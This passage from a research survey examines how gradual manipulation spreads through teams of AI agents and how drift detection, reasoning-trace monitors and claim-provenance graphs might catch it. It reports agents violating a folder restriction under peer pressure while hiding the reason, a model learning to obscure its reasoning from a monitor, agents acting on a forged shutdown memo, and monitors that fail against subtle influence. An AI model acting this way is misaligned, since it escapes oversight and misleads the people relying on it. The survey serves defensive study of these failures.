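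They also propose looking for evidence or reasoning steps that remove an unusual amount of uncertainty in favour of the false conclusion. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question peaks at one bit when the probability is 50% and falls to zero at certainty. In the supplier example, entropy is 0.72 bits at both 20% and 80%. It rises over the first five handoffs and then falls by less than 0.1 bits at each of the remaining five, so a search for sharp drops would probably find nothing. The method seems better suited to an attack that depends on one decisive item.

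Comparing agents that gathered their evidence separately might help reveal manipulation, because those that read a slanted file could stand out. Another suggestion is to have several models read the same material and treat unusually close agreement as a warning sign. This might be less useful, because strong honest evidence also produces agreement and a slanted file may mislead very different models in the same way.

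Tracing each conclusion to its evidence looks more promising for teams. Hu and colleagues suggest flagging causal links that no evidence supports. For example, if a supplier hired a quality manager and later passed an audit, an agent might claim that the manager fixed the brake parts, although no document connects the two events. A trace could expose that claim, but it would not reveal that half of the six-document file is missing, because the agent's conclusion follows from the documents it has. To notice the omission, the detector would need a list of what the file should contain, such as every inspection report from the past two years.

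### Effects that surface later

Influence can also outlast the discussion where it began, because agents store what they read. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examined OpenClaw, an agent system that runs tasks in the background and routinely saves material to memory. Misleading content that an agent merely encountered could enter its lasting memory and later affect what it did. Mixing the content with other material greatly reduced this effect but did not remove it.

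Emergence World 2, a simulation by the startup Emergence, provides an example of a long delay (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). It had eight worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several.

Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that Emergence attacked the agents in three waves between the fourth and seventh days. The agents first received a malicious link from an unknown sender, then a similar message that seemed to come from another resident, and finally a message with harmful instructions in its text. Agents in all seven worlds that faced the attack recognised the danger and warned others. Some still interacted with the material, and in several cases agents saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried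 to open the malicious link again. The science news site Techno-Science points out that a check immediately after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

The 46-hour delay comes from one incident and may not be typical. Emergence had designed the worlds to expose weaknesses, and the attack used an overt malicious link instead of gradual persuasion. Fewer than 80 agents faced it, because the world that ran on Grok died out on the fourth day. Even so, the incident shows that a detector may need to connect an action with a message that arrived nearly two days earlier.

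Correcting false information did not end its influence either. On the tenth day, Emergence showed the agents a forged memo about a planned law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their own world. Inc. Russia reports that agents in every affected world acted before checking it. In the DeepSeek world, several agents published a refutation after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. A detector that stopped tracking the memo once it was refuted would have missed this later circulation.

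Messages in long-running teams may also become harder to understand. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the share of messages that the researchers could not understand reached about 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, but almost always stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. Agents in the GPT world used "clean null" to mean a verified absence of a signal, which they treated as evidence. A detector unfamiliar with the phrase could not tell that an agent was citing evidence or judge how strong it was.

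Memory can also hide where drift began. The supplier team might save a note in March that the inspection problems are minor, and another team might retrieve it in June. If the June assessment starts at 80% and stays there, the June logs contain no drift. The detector would have to trace the note back to March and compare it with the inspection report.

### Why drift alone proves nothing

Ordinary work also changes what models conclude. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models for their positions on 51 political survey questions before and after a reading or research task. No other agent tried to persuade the models during either task. In the reading task, they read texts up to 80,000 words long by or about political and historical figures. In the research task, they searched the web for material on such topics and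 wrote a report.

The researchers also tested behaviour by giving the models practical choices that implied a position. A model that supported a ban on single-use plastics, for example, might have to choose between plastic and reusable utensils. The table gives the share of positions that changed.

| Model | Stated belief after reading | Stated belief after research | Behaviour after reading | Behaviour after research |
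|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

In all six models, stated beliefs changed less after research than after reading. This may be because the models chose their own sources in the research task, while the reading task gave them long texts with a consistent political leaning. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts for the conservative texts that Geng and colleagues examined. Some of these texts are works of advocacy, so "ordinary reading" does not mean neutral reading. The smallest changes may also include normal variation between answers.

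At these rates, an alarm that responded to every change would produce far more false alarms than genuine ones. If the conclusion changed during ordinary work in 10% of harmless supplier assessments, 990 harmless cases would produce 99 false alarms, compared with at most ten genuine ones from the ten attacks. The true rate for supplier assessments could be quite different, because political questions often have no correct answer and a factual file may make a model less likely to change its view.

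A detector that records only the probabilities agents report could also miss drift in what they do. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices. In the supplier case, the team's estimate could stay at 20% while an agent began to place orders.

Harmful drift does not prove that anyone intended it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that turned notes from harmless interactions into rules and later used them where they did not apply. One agent correctly repaired outdated software tests and saved a rule to update tests that fail. It later rewrote a correct test, and the change gave an unknown role administrator rights. A filter for malicious content would have had nothing to find, because every interaction was benign and the agent wrote the note itself.

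A team can also be manipulated without its estimate drifting. Suppose the supplier fails another inspection, and unsafe suppliers fail it four times as often as safe ones. The team's estimate that the supplier is safe should fall from 20% to about 6%. If a manipulator persuades the team to dismiss the result, the estimate stays at 20%. The drift is then zero, but the unsupported shift is +1.39 in log-odds, half as large as the one that took the team from 20% to 80%.

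## Does the influence show in the agents' written reasoning?

A detector that finds a suspicious shift still has to work out the cause, and the agent's reasoning trace is the obvious place to look. Suppose the agent drafting the brake-parts recommendation raises its estimate from 50% to 57%. If it writes "the others are more confident now, so I will go higher", a monitor can raise an alarm at once. But the monitor has much less evidence of influence if the agent writes only about the supplier's new quality manager, even if the others' confidence was the real cause.

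### Faithfulness and monitorability

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor can detect it from what the agent writes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one of these properties does not establish the other.

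Under their strict definitions, a reasoning step is faithful only if the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) encode the step's content and this encoding helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable only if a monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer, on cases not used to build the monitor. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the trace, and a better monitor may detect a behaviour that a weaker one missed in the same trace.

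In the supplier team, an agent might write that it is raising its estimate because the inspection findings were minor, and that might be its actual reason. The trace would then be faithful, but a monitor without the inspection report couldn't tell that the reason is wrong. Another agent might copy its teammates' estimate and then justify it with the supplier's accounts. That trace would be unfaithful, but a monitor with the accounts could see that they don't support the increase.

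#### A monitor that failed with the answer in front of it

Li and colleagues tested the distinction on DeepSeek-14B, a model with public weights, which analysed code for security flaws. They found a pattern in its activations associated with identifying a flaw and suppressed it while the model wrote new analyses. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, so it is modest evidence that the written step of identifying a flaw was connected to the verdict.

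A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, far more help than a monitor would normally get. They chose the right grade in 42% of cases, while a program that always answered "correct" would have scored 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

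In one of these, the model claimed that a text containing null characters would overflow a block of memory. The jury accepted the claim unanimously, but the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow the model described could not occur. A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades, while the jury agreed only slightly with either those grades or the expert's. The material therefore contained useful evidence that the jury did not use.

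The wording of a trace can also sway the model that judges it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) showed this by rewriting agents' reasoning while leaving their actions unchanged.

#### A monitor that succeeded without proof of faithfulness

In a second study, Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not. Seven analyses of the models' activations did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes, so the faithfulness of the reasoning traces remains unverified. The traces could still be faithful, because the computation may have been spread across the model.

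A rule that used only the final answers did just as well as the monitor, so the traces may have contributed nothing. Anyone who evaluates a trace-reading detector for teams of agents could make the same comparison. If a program that uses only the team's estimates catches as many attacks, the extra work of reading the traces is hard to justify.

### Why traces are still worth reading

Models often write down what they have been told to hide. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) summarises several experiments on this. Zolkowski and colleagues found that models attempting a secret side task frequently revealed their intent in their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues found that models asked to evade a monitor succeeded only with detailed strategies or repeated attempts. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that reasoning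 models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, even when instructed to.

Traces can also reveal more than actions do. Baker and colleagues caught more cases of models gaming a task's scoring when their monitor read the reasoning as well as the actions. But a model they trained against the monitor learned to obscure its reasoning. An operator who penalises agents for suspicious thoughts could therefore end up with agents that behave no better and are harder to monitor.

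A model can't complete some tasks without writing down the intermediate steps. Emmons and colleagues tested influences that a model could act on only by doing arithmetic in several stages, and found no cases in which the influence changed the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

The Hugging Face incident fits this more hopeful evidence, since many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. But those agents knew they were breaking a limit. An agent that reads a slightly softened summary has no such violation to acknowledge. Most of the experiments above don't test this case, because they gave the model an instruction or an incentive to hide something.

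### Direct instructions and passing remarks

Duzan and Cooper Stickland compared the two situations. They gave seven reasoning models a task and recorded their usual answers. They repeated the task with an added detail that should not have mattered, such as a remark that one of two airlines had been criticised for its labour practices. In the direct version, the user told the model to act on the detail and not to reveal that it had. In the casual version, the same detail appeared as an aside.

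A monitor based on GPT-5 then read each trace and judged whether the detail had influenced the answer. The detection rates below cover only cases where the answer or rating had shifted. The last column gives the rates with an added prompt that a developer might use to keep the model focused on its task.

| Task | Example of the added detail | Direct instruction | Casual remark | Casual remark with developer prompt |
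|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | An ethical concern about one option | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | The essay's author is the grader's boss | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | Correct answers to the examples all share one position | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
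| Writing code with a free choice of software library | A colleague prefers one library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The casual version reduced detection by 46 percentage points for everyday choices and 41 for multiple-choice questions. It made almost no difference in coding, where the models nearly always mentioned the remark. Within the rating task, the monitor did slightly better with casual remarks than with direct instructions for essays, but worse for applicants, patients and creative writing. An operator can't assume that a detection rate measured on one task will hold on another.

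Duzan and Cooper Stickland also calculated a score that combines detecting real influence with avoiding false alarms. For casual remarks, the score was between 0.16 and 0.49 on three of the four tasks and 0.81 in coding. Guan and colleagues had reported scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across a broad set of other tests. The choice of tests can therefore make reading traces look much more dependable than it is against this sort of influence.

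The monitor had an easier job than one that watches a real team. Duzan and Cooper Stickland told it exactly which detail to look for, whereas a monitor of the supplier team wouldn't be told which of several hundred sentences was slanted. However, it wasn't told whether the model's answer had changed, which would have been a useful clue. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements in 88% of the 120 cases they checked, so grading errors probably explain little of the gap. For the three Claude models, the monitor could read only the provider's summaries of the traces. Li and colleagues warn that such summaries may omit hesitation and changes of mind that a monitor needs to see.

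#### How an ordinary prompt hid the influence

In the everyday choices, the developer prompt told the models to analyse practical factors such as price and timing, and to disregard the user's passing remarks. These remarks still changed the models' choices almost as often as before, but the models stopped giving them as a reason, and detection fell to between 2% and 7% for every model.

In many of the cases that the monitor missed in the rating task, the model discussed the irrelevant detail and explicitly dismissed it, but its rating still shifted. For example, a patient's comment that Mercury was in retrograde could affect a medical rating. A monitor will miss such cases if it treats the dismissal as evidence that the detail had no effect. With a prompt to focus on substance, detection in the medical cases fell from 42% to 5%.

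The manufacturer might reasonably tell its agents to judge the supplier only from the documents. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results suggest that this instruction could stop agents from mentioning their teammates' opinions in the traces even though those opinions still influenced them. The results come from single models rather than teams, so this is an inference, but it fits the Taiwanese chains, where only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons restated a specific claim from the comments that had influenced them.

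#### When acting on the detail takes several steps

Duzan and Cooper Stickland then made the influence harder to take in at a glance. They scattered a chain of facts through the prompt instead of stating that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws. In a shortened version of the chain, one company operates the airline under licence and contracts its ground handling to a second company, which was fined for withholding overtime pay. The model has to connect these facts before they can affect its choice.

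Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51% on the details the researchers could rewrite in this way. It rose most for models where it had been lowest, such as Claude Opus 4.5 (from 6% to 76%). For Grok 3 Mini, it rose only from 31% to 33%. In coding, where detection was already high, the chains made no real difference.

The monitor still missed about half of the shifts in the everyday choices. Monitors may also have less to read if future models can do more without written reasoning. Most of the seven models needed written reasoning to connect six facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could do this without it, so the researchers had to use chains of 15 facts for those two.

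Gradual manipulation seldom requires the influenced agent to do this much work. When a summary changes "failed inspection" to "an inspection with findings", the next agent can form a milder view of the supplier without connecting any facts. The casual remarks are therefore probably a better guide than the chains to how often that agent's trace would reveal the influence.

### Influence from teammates

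Laurmaa's experiment at Check Point comes closer to testing a team, although the agent's teammates followed a script. The agent opened the forbidden folder more often as more teammates reversed their position. Four reversals raised the rate from 44% to 74%, and in an earlier version of the experiment, one reversal raised it from 33% to 48%.

In more than 400 violations that occurred after at least one teammate had reversed its position, the agent never gave a teammate as its reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of these cases, and in the rest it referred to an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. The agent did mention its teammates while they supported the rule. In one run, it posted that "all agents confirm restriction is explicit". After they reversed, it opened the folder without mentioning them.

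Laurmaa could attribute the change to the teammates because the runs were identical except for the number of reversals. An investigator with only one run's log would have seen a violation with either no explanation or a misleading one. Laurmaa therefore recommends recording, in order, every message the agent received before it acted.

His evidence comes from the agent's explanations, and he doesn't report whether a fuller reasoning trace mentioned the teammates. The low rate of explanation may reflect the agent's setup more than what a monitor could have learned from it. Check Point also has a commercial interest here, because its product judges agents by their actions rather than their words. The scripted messages seem to be a fair substitute for real ones, at least in this scenario, since messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were equally influential.

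#### A correct derivation followed by a wrong answer

Sometimes the trace contains a sign that something went wrong. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, asked three models to find an identification code by connecting three facts in a long, cluttered log. The prompt always contained a wrong code. In some runs, they also told the models that named AI models would review the answer and, when there were at least two reviewers, that all of them had agreed on the wrong code. The reviewers existed only in the prompt, so no agents exchanged messages.

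The clearest result came from GPT-5.4 when Shehata and Li set the puzzle among descriptions of software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench. Its accuracy fell from 100% with no reviewers to 23% with two. A model from another company graded the traces by how many of the three facts they cited, and the average grade was 0.68 out of 1. Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4 often derived the correct answer and then submitted the one that its supposed peers preferred.

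The two averages don't show how many individual runs followed this pattern. The grade counts the facts a trace cites but doesn't fully check its argument, and a trace that cites none of the facts still receives 0.2. However, even if every correct answer had a trace with a perfect grade, the traces behind the wrong answers would still have averaged about 0.58, so many of them must have cited at least some of the facts that pointed to the right code.

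Grades awarded by another model can't establish whether GPT-5.4 "knew" the answer and deliberately gave a false one, as the newsletter alphasignalai points out in *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One*. A model might cite the relevant facts and still give more weight to the reviewers' apparent agreement, without intending to deceive.

Without settling that question, a monitor could check whether the final answer follows from the reasoning before it, and raise an alarm when it doesn't. This would work only if the model normally writes out its reasoning. In the SWE-bench setting, GPT-5.4 cited nearly all the facts when there were no reviewers. When the puzzle appeared among questions from another benchmark, GAIA, the model cited almost none of them, even though it answered every question correctly. Shehata and Li accept that their measure can't reveal a discarded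 derivation in the GAIA setting, because the model hardly writes one down.

The check would probably be less effective against gradual manipulation. In the puzzle, the correct facts remained in the log, so an agent's trace could include them even when its answer didn't reflect them. In the supplier team, the drafting agent reads the slanted summary instead of the original inspection report. The manipulation has already altered its premises, so its conclusion may follow from its reasoning.

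#### Agreement matters more than an audience

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong code in response to the reviewers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell as low as 59%. Announcing a single reviewer who had endorsed no answer changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and setting. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 on the conversation benchmark Multi-Challenge, accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. According to alphasignalai, which examined an earlier version of the paper, the model mostly failed to engage with the puzzle rather than copying a wrong answer.

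A separate experiment also suggests that claimed agreement has an effect of its own. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model gave way on 36% of humanities questions when it read several anonymous opinions supporting a wrong answer. The rate rose to 81% when the opinions were followed by a line stating that they agreed. Attaching names to the opinions did not raise it further.

This means a monitor can look outside the trace, at the messages the agent received. The agent may not write that it followed the group, but the monitor could still find the message that announced a consensus and check what evidence supports it. Laurmaa's reversals would be harder to find this way, because each teammate reported only its own change of mind and none said that the group agreed.

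Shehata and Li defend their use of invented reviewers by arguing that a model in a real team also receives its peers' messages as text. This is a reasonable point about the form of the input, but real teammates can also give reasons, answer objections and change their positions, so the accuracy figures may not apply to a live discussion.

### Can an agent notice changes to its own reasoning?

A manipulator who controls an agent's software or memory could alter the reasoning itself, for example by adding a sentence to a half-finished trace and letting the agent continue from there. If the agent noticed that it had not written the sentence, the team would have a useful warning.

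Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four openly available models could tell when their reasoning had been altered. They collected traces of each model's earlier work on problems and altered half of them. They cut the second half of some traces, replaced some with a different model's, and added an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest to some. They then showed the model a trace, warned it that someone might have changed its reasoning, and asked whether anyone had.

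The models usually did only modestly better than guessing, and often the difference was not statistically significant. This was true even for many of the traces with half the reasoning missing. In early trials without a warning, accuracy was no better than chance. The models were also about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own, so they seem to have relied on a general ability to notice odd text rather than on familiarity with their own reasoning.

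Napa and colleagues then told the models that one step had been changed, explained how, and asked them to find it. On general-knowledge questions, the models found the rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They found a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few per cent of cases. There were some impressive exceptions. Kimi K2.5, for example, noticed that a trace discussed the answer options in order but skipped from G to I.

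The rainforest sentence was easy to find because it had nothing to do with the problem. When Napa and colleagues replaced it with an on-topic sentence that didn't follow from the preceding reasoning, the models' accuracy at detecting changes fell well below chance. This is probably because a model can only catch such a sentence by checking whether the argument still holds, and the familiar subject gives it little reason to check.

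A manipulator would choose a relevant sentence, such as "the spring findings have since been addressed" in the supplier case, which would fit easily into an agent's notes on the inspection. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models, because their providers don't let outsiders insert text into a trace. Stronger models, or models with special training, might be better at noticing insertions. For now, an operator would be safer storing a protected copy of each trace as the agent writes it and having an ordinary program check later versions against that copy. This would expose a sentence added afterwards, but not one the agent wrote itself after reading a slanted summary.

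## Can checking claims and their sources catch it?

Checking claims can catch gradual manipulation if the check goes back to the original evidence. Comparing messages only with one another takes less work, but a false story passes if it stays consistent.

### What a message can be checked against

A monitor can check a message against itself, against earlier messages, against other agents' answers, or against outside evidence.

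Checking a message for internal consistency can reveal a contradiction, a wrong sum or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasons given, but it can't reveal that a consistent message is false. In the brake-parts case, it would catch an agent that called the inspection findings serious in one sentence and minor in the next.

Comparing a message with earlier ones can reveal that an agent has reversed a claim, for example by changing "failed" to "passed". Softened wording is harder to catch. A supplier that failed an inspection has almost certainly had "an inspection with findings", so a search for contradictions finds nothing wrong with the second description. A monitor could instead check whether the new summary still implies the old one. "An inspection with findings" doesn't imply a failure, so this test would detect the loss. But every summary leaves something out, so the test would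 also raise many false alarms.

Comparing agents' answers can expose one agent that disagrees with the rest. It fails when the whole team has accepted the same mistake, and it can flag the wrong agent. Only one member of the supplier team has read the inspection report, so the agent that still calls the supplier unsafe may be the honest one.

Outside evidence can expose a false claim that every agent believes. The inspection report would show that the findings were serious. This check takes more work because somebody has to choose the documents and the monitor has to read them correctly. The documents may also be wrong, and checking the claims in a message won't reveal true facts that a manipulator has left out.

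### Five claims with one false premise

Suppose the supplier's website states that it has repaired the faults, although it has repaired nothing. The team builds five claims on that page.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A. The supplier has repaired the faults found in spring | The supplier's website |
| B. The failed inspection no longer describes its products | A |
| C. Its brake parts now meet the safety standard | A |
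| D. The late accounts are the only remaining problem | B and C |
| E. The manufacturer can rely on the supplier | C and D |

Each claim is coherent, none contradicts an earlier one, and all the agents agree, so the three checks that use only messages find nothing. The inspection report doesn't contradict A either, because a supplier can fail an inspection in spring and make repairs in summer. A monitor with the report has to check whether any independent document supports the repairs, and none does.

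Tracing the team's five favourable claims shows that they all depend on one web page, which the supplier wrote about itself and nobody has verified. E rests on C and D, D rests on B and C, and both B and C rest on A, which comes from that page.

The trace shows which claim to check first, though it doesn't prove that A is false. If the manufacturer asks for the repair records and the supplier has none, all five claims lose their support. If an independent laboratory had tested the parts, C would have a second path that didn't pass through A. The trace depends on a complete record. If the agent that introduced A never named the website, the path would end at that agent's message.

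### Keeping a graph of what each claim rests on

In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that maintains such a graph during a conversation. A language model called the Interpreter reads each turn, extracts its claims and classifies the turn as one or more of eight operations. An ordinary program then updates the graph.

| Operation | What the turn does | Effect on the graph |
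|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reports a fact | Adds an active claim with no supporting links |
| Hypothesize | Proposes an explanation | Adds an active claim and links it to its support |
| Support | Gives evidence for a claim | Links the claim to that evidence |
| Undermine | Gives evidence against a claim | Marks an active claim as weakened |
| Revise | Retracts or contradicts a claim | Marks the claim as abandoned |
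| Expand awareness | Raises a possibility nobody had considered | Adds the possibility without asserting it |
| Resolve | Settles a claim | Marks the claim as resolved |
| Question | Asks about something unexplained | Adds an open question |

To check a new statement, the program starts at the matching claim in the graph and follows its links back through everything it depends on. The statement is "grounded" only if every claim along the way is active or resolved, which the program can check without a language model.

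If an agent withdraws claim A in the supplier example, the Revise operation marks A as abandoned. The program can follow the links forwards from A and report that B, C, D and E depended on it. Those four claims keep their labels, but any later statement that relies on one of them will fail the check because its path leads back to A.

Under this strict rule, withdrawing A would make C fail even if the graph also linked C to an independent laboratory test that remained valid. Someone would then have to review C again, which is safer than ignoring the withdrawal but adds false alarms.

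But until someone withdraws A, all five claims pass. An observation needs no support to enter the graph as active, and the graph records which agent reported it rather than the website where the agent found it. "Grounded" therefore means that the conversation supports a statement, which may still be false. He et al. also assume that an attacker cannot alter the conversation record from which the Interpreter builds the graph. A manipulator in the team writes part of that record, so the guarantee offers little protection against that agent.

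#### What the tests measured

He and colleagues mainly tested whether the graph helps a model answer questions after facts have changed. They compared it with retrieval, which looks up passages relevant to the question but may return old and new facts together.

ReviseQA requires a model to reconsider a conclusion after each of seven edits to the facts. GPT-4o answered correctly after all seven in 16% of the 930 scenarios when it read the raw text, 24% with retrieval and 35% with the graph. On a second benchmark, which replaces 35–40% of its facts as it goes, five models using retrieval correctly answered 4–13% of the questions that required linking several facts. With the graph, they answered 64–74%.

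The benefit was smaller in long, open-ended conversations. When a relevant premise had been revised during the conversation, the average score was 0.249 with the graph and 0.202 with retrieval. When every premise was still valid, the scores were effectively the same, at 0.347 with the graph and 0.353 with retrieval.

The researchers also tested retractions in 64 scenarios for which they already had the correct links. Following the links all the way found exactly the affected steps in every scenario, while looking only one link ahead did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of reasoning, and 61 when given a much longer file. The graph's main advantage in this test was therefore speed and cost. All these tests used honest changes to the facts, so the results don't show how often the graph would expose a manipulator.

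#### When the Interpreter makes a mistake

The program's guarantees apply only to the links in the graph, and the Interpreter can get these wrong. If it misses a link, a conclusion remains active after its premise is withdrawn. If it invents one, a sound conclusion fails. If it mistakes a retraction for an ordinary observation, the withdrawn claim remains active.

How often a model records a withdrawn premise depends on the text. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that withdrew a relevant premise. It did much worse on a 13-turn conversation, written by the researchers, in which engineers trace a computer failure. Even with full definitions and a summary of the graph, GPT-4o labelled only 52% of turns exactly right, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 63%. A retraction depends on the four turns where the status of a claim or the range of possibilities changed, and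 on those GPT-4o scored 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30%. Many of the wrong answers were partly right, and newer models may do better.

Gradual softening could go undetected even if the Interpreter worked perfectly. Under He and colleagues' rules, an explicit contradiction counts as a revision, but an implicit restatement with a new value counts as another observation. "An inspection with findings" would probably enter the graph alongside "the supplier failed its inspection", and both would remain active. An agent could then build on the softer version and pass every check.

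One safeguard is to start again when the graph looks unreliable. *BoardroomAI* (2026), a design for group decisions that people can steer, normally updates only the claims that a change affects. It restarts in full if its confidence in the extracted links is low or the change affects too much of the graph. But a missed link might not trigger a restart if the model's confidence doesn't drop, and agents that restart with the same slanted documents may reach the same conclusion.

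### Blocking false claims as they spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how a false claim spreads when agents reuse one another's messages, and built a layer that can stop it. Their model gives each agent i a probability s of having adopted the claim by round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))]

β (beta) is the chance that one teammate who has adopted the claim passes it on to a reader in a given round. δ (delta) is the chance that an agent who has adopted the claim drops it. The product ∏ runs over every teammate j whose messages agent i reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on.

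For teams in a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. An agent that reads a message from one convinced teammate has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in the next round. If it reads messages from three, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The formula describes how agents respond to repetition, whether or not the repetition adds evidence. It counts each teammate as a separate chance of adoption, even if all three copied the claim from the same web page.

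When few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts that adoption will grow if βρ(A) is greater than δ. The table A records who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly those links feed back into one another. In a fully connected team of six, ρ(A) is 5, so βρ(A) would be 1.85 and the claim would spread quickly. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0, so the test never predicts growth, even though a false claim can still travel from one end to the other. Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk.

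#### How far one claim travelled

The researchers tested teams built with six common software frameworks, putting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the notice. Some of these teams included agents whose job was to review the others' work.

In separate experiments, the attacker could only insert messages. A bare false claim seldom affected the final result, although it succeeded in 47% of runs in one setting. Adding an appeal to authority, such as "per company policy", raised the success rate to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. The agents seem to have judged the claim partly by how it was presented, which a check against outside evidence could ignore.

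#### What the tracking layer records and blocks

Xie and colleagues' defence sits between the agents and splits every message into small claims. It stores each claim in a "lineage graph" with its source, its time and its links to claims that support or contradict it. It then compares the claim with those it has already confirmed:

- Green claims follow from confirmed ones, so the layer passes them on.
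- Red claims contradict confirmed ones. The layer blocks the message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- Yellow claims neither follow from confirmed claims nor contradict them.

The operator chooses how to treat yellow claims. The Speed setting passes them on with a warning and keeps them out of the confirmed set. The Balanced setting verifies those from influential agents, such as the one that writes the summary, and the Strict setting verifies all yellow claims. The layer verifies claims using GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

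The researchers tested the layer on three of the six frameworks. The table shows the share of runs in which the final result did not contain the false claim. "Self-review" means agents only reread their own work before sending it.

| Framework | Packaging of the claim | Self-review | Speed | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | Company policy | 5% | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| MetaGPT (chain) | Security emergency | 19% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
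| AutoGen (mesh) | Company policy | 6% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | Security emergency | 3% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| LangGraph (star) | Company policy | 1% | 58% | 86% | 85% |
| LangGraph (star) | Security emergency | 1% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

According to the abstract, the layer protected at least 89% of runs, but this is an average across frameworks and attacks, and protection was considerably lower on LangGraph. Strict used nearly three times as much text processing per successful run as Speed, but raised average protection only from 89% to 94%.

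Blocking mattered as much as detection. With detection but no blocking, only 3% of runs avoided the false claim, about the same as with no defence. But blocking too much can make the results unusable. AGrail, an existing tool that checks whole messages, kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both usable and free of the false claim, compared with 88% with Speed.

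These are the best results here for stopping a false claim, but the attack was easier to isolate than gradual manipulation because it inserted one definite falsehood at the start and did not adapt to the defence. In the supplier case, the layer would probably mark "an inspection with findings" green, because it follows from the confirmed failure. It might mark "minor findings" yellow. Speed would then let the claim through with a warning, while Strict could catch it if the knowledge base contained the inspection report. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that recording only whether each agent adopted a claim can miss partial acceptance and gradual changes in meaning.

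### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement is strong evidence only when the agents could have made different mistakes. If they share a source, their agreement may add no evidence beyond that source, as in the earlier example of the repeated news article. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online auction in which the seller controls several bidders. A real buyer sees what looks like strong demand and concludes that the item is valuable, although nobody has provided new information about it.

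A shared model can have a similar effect even when the agents read different documents. Suppose each of three agents wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim 20% of the time. All three will accept such a claim in 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if they are copies that always make the same errors. Real copies probably fall in between, because their instructions, documents and random choices differ. In the Taiwanese chains, agents were more likely to repeat a stance that conflicted with their own reading when that stance came from a copy of the same model.

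*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared teams whose agents all used the same model with teams that mixed models. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading one another's answers. The main team combined GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Jamshidi's defence checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to agents that had made false claims, and switched off those that made too many.

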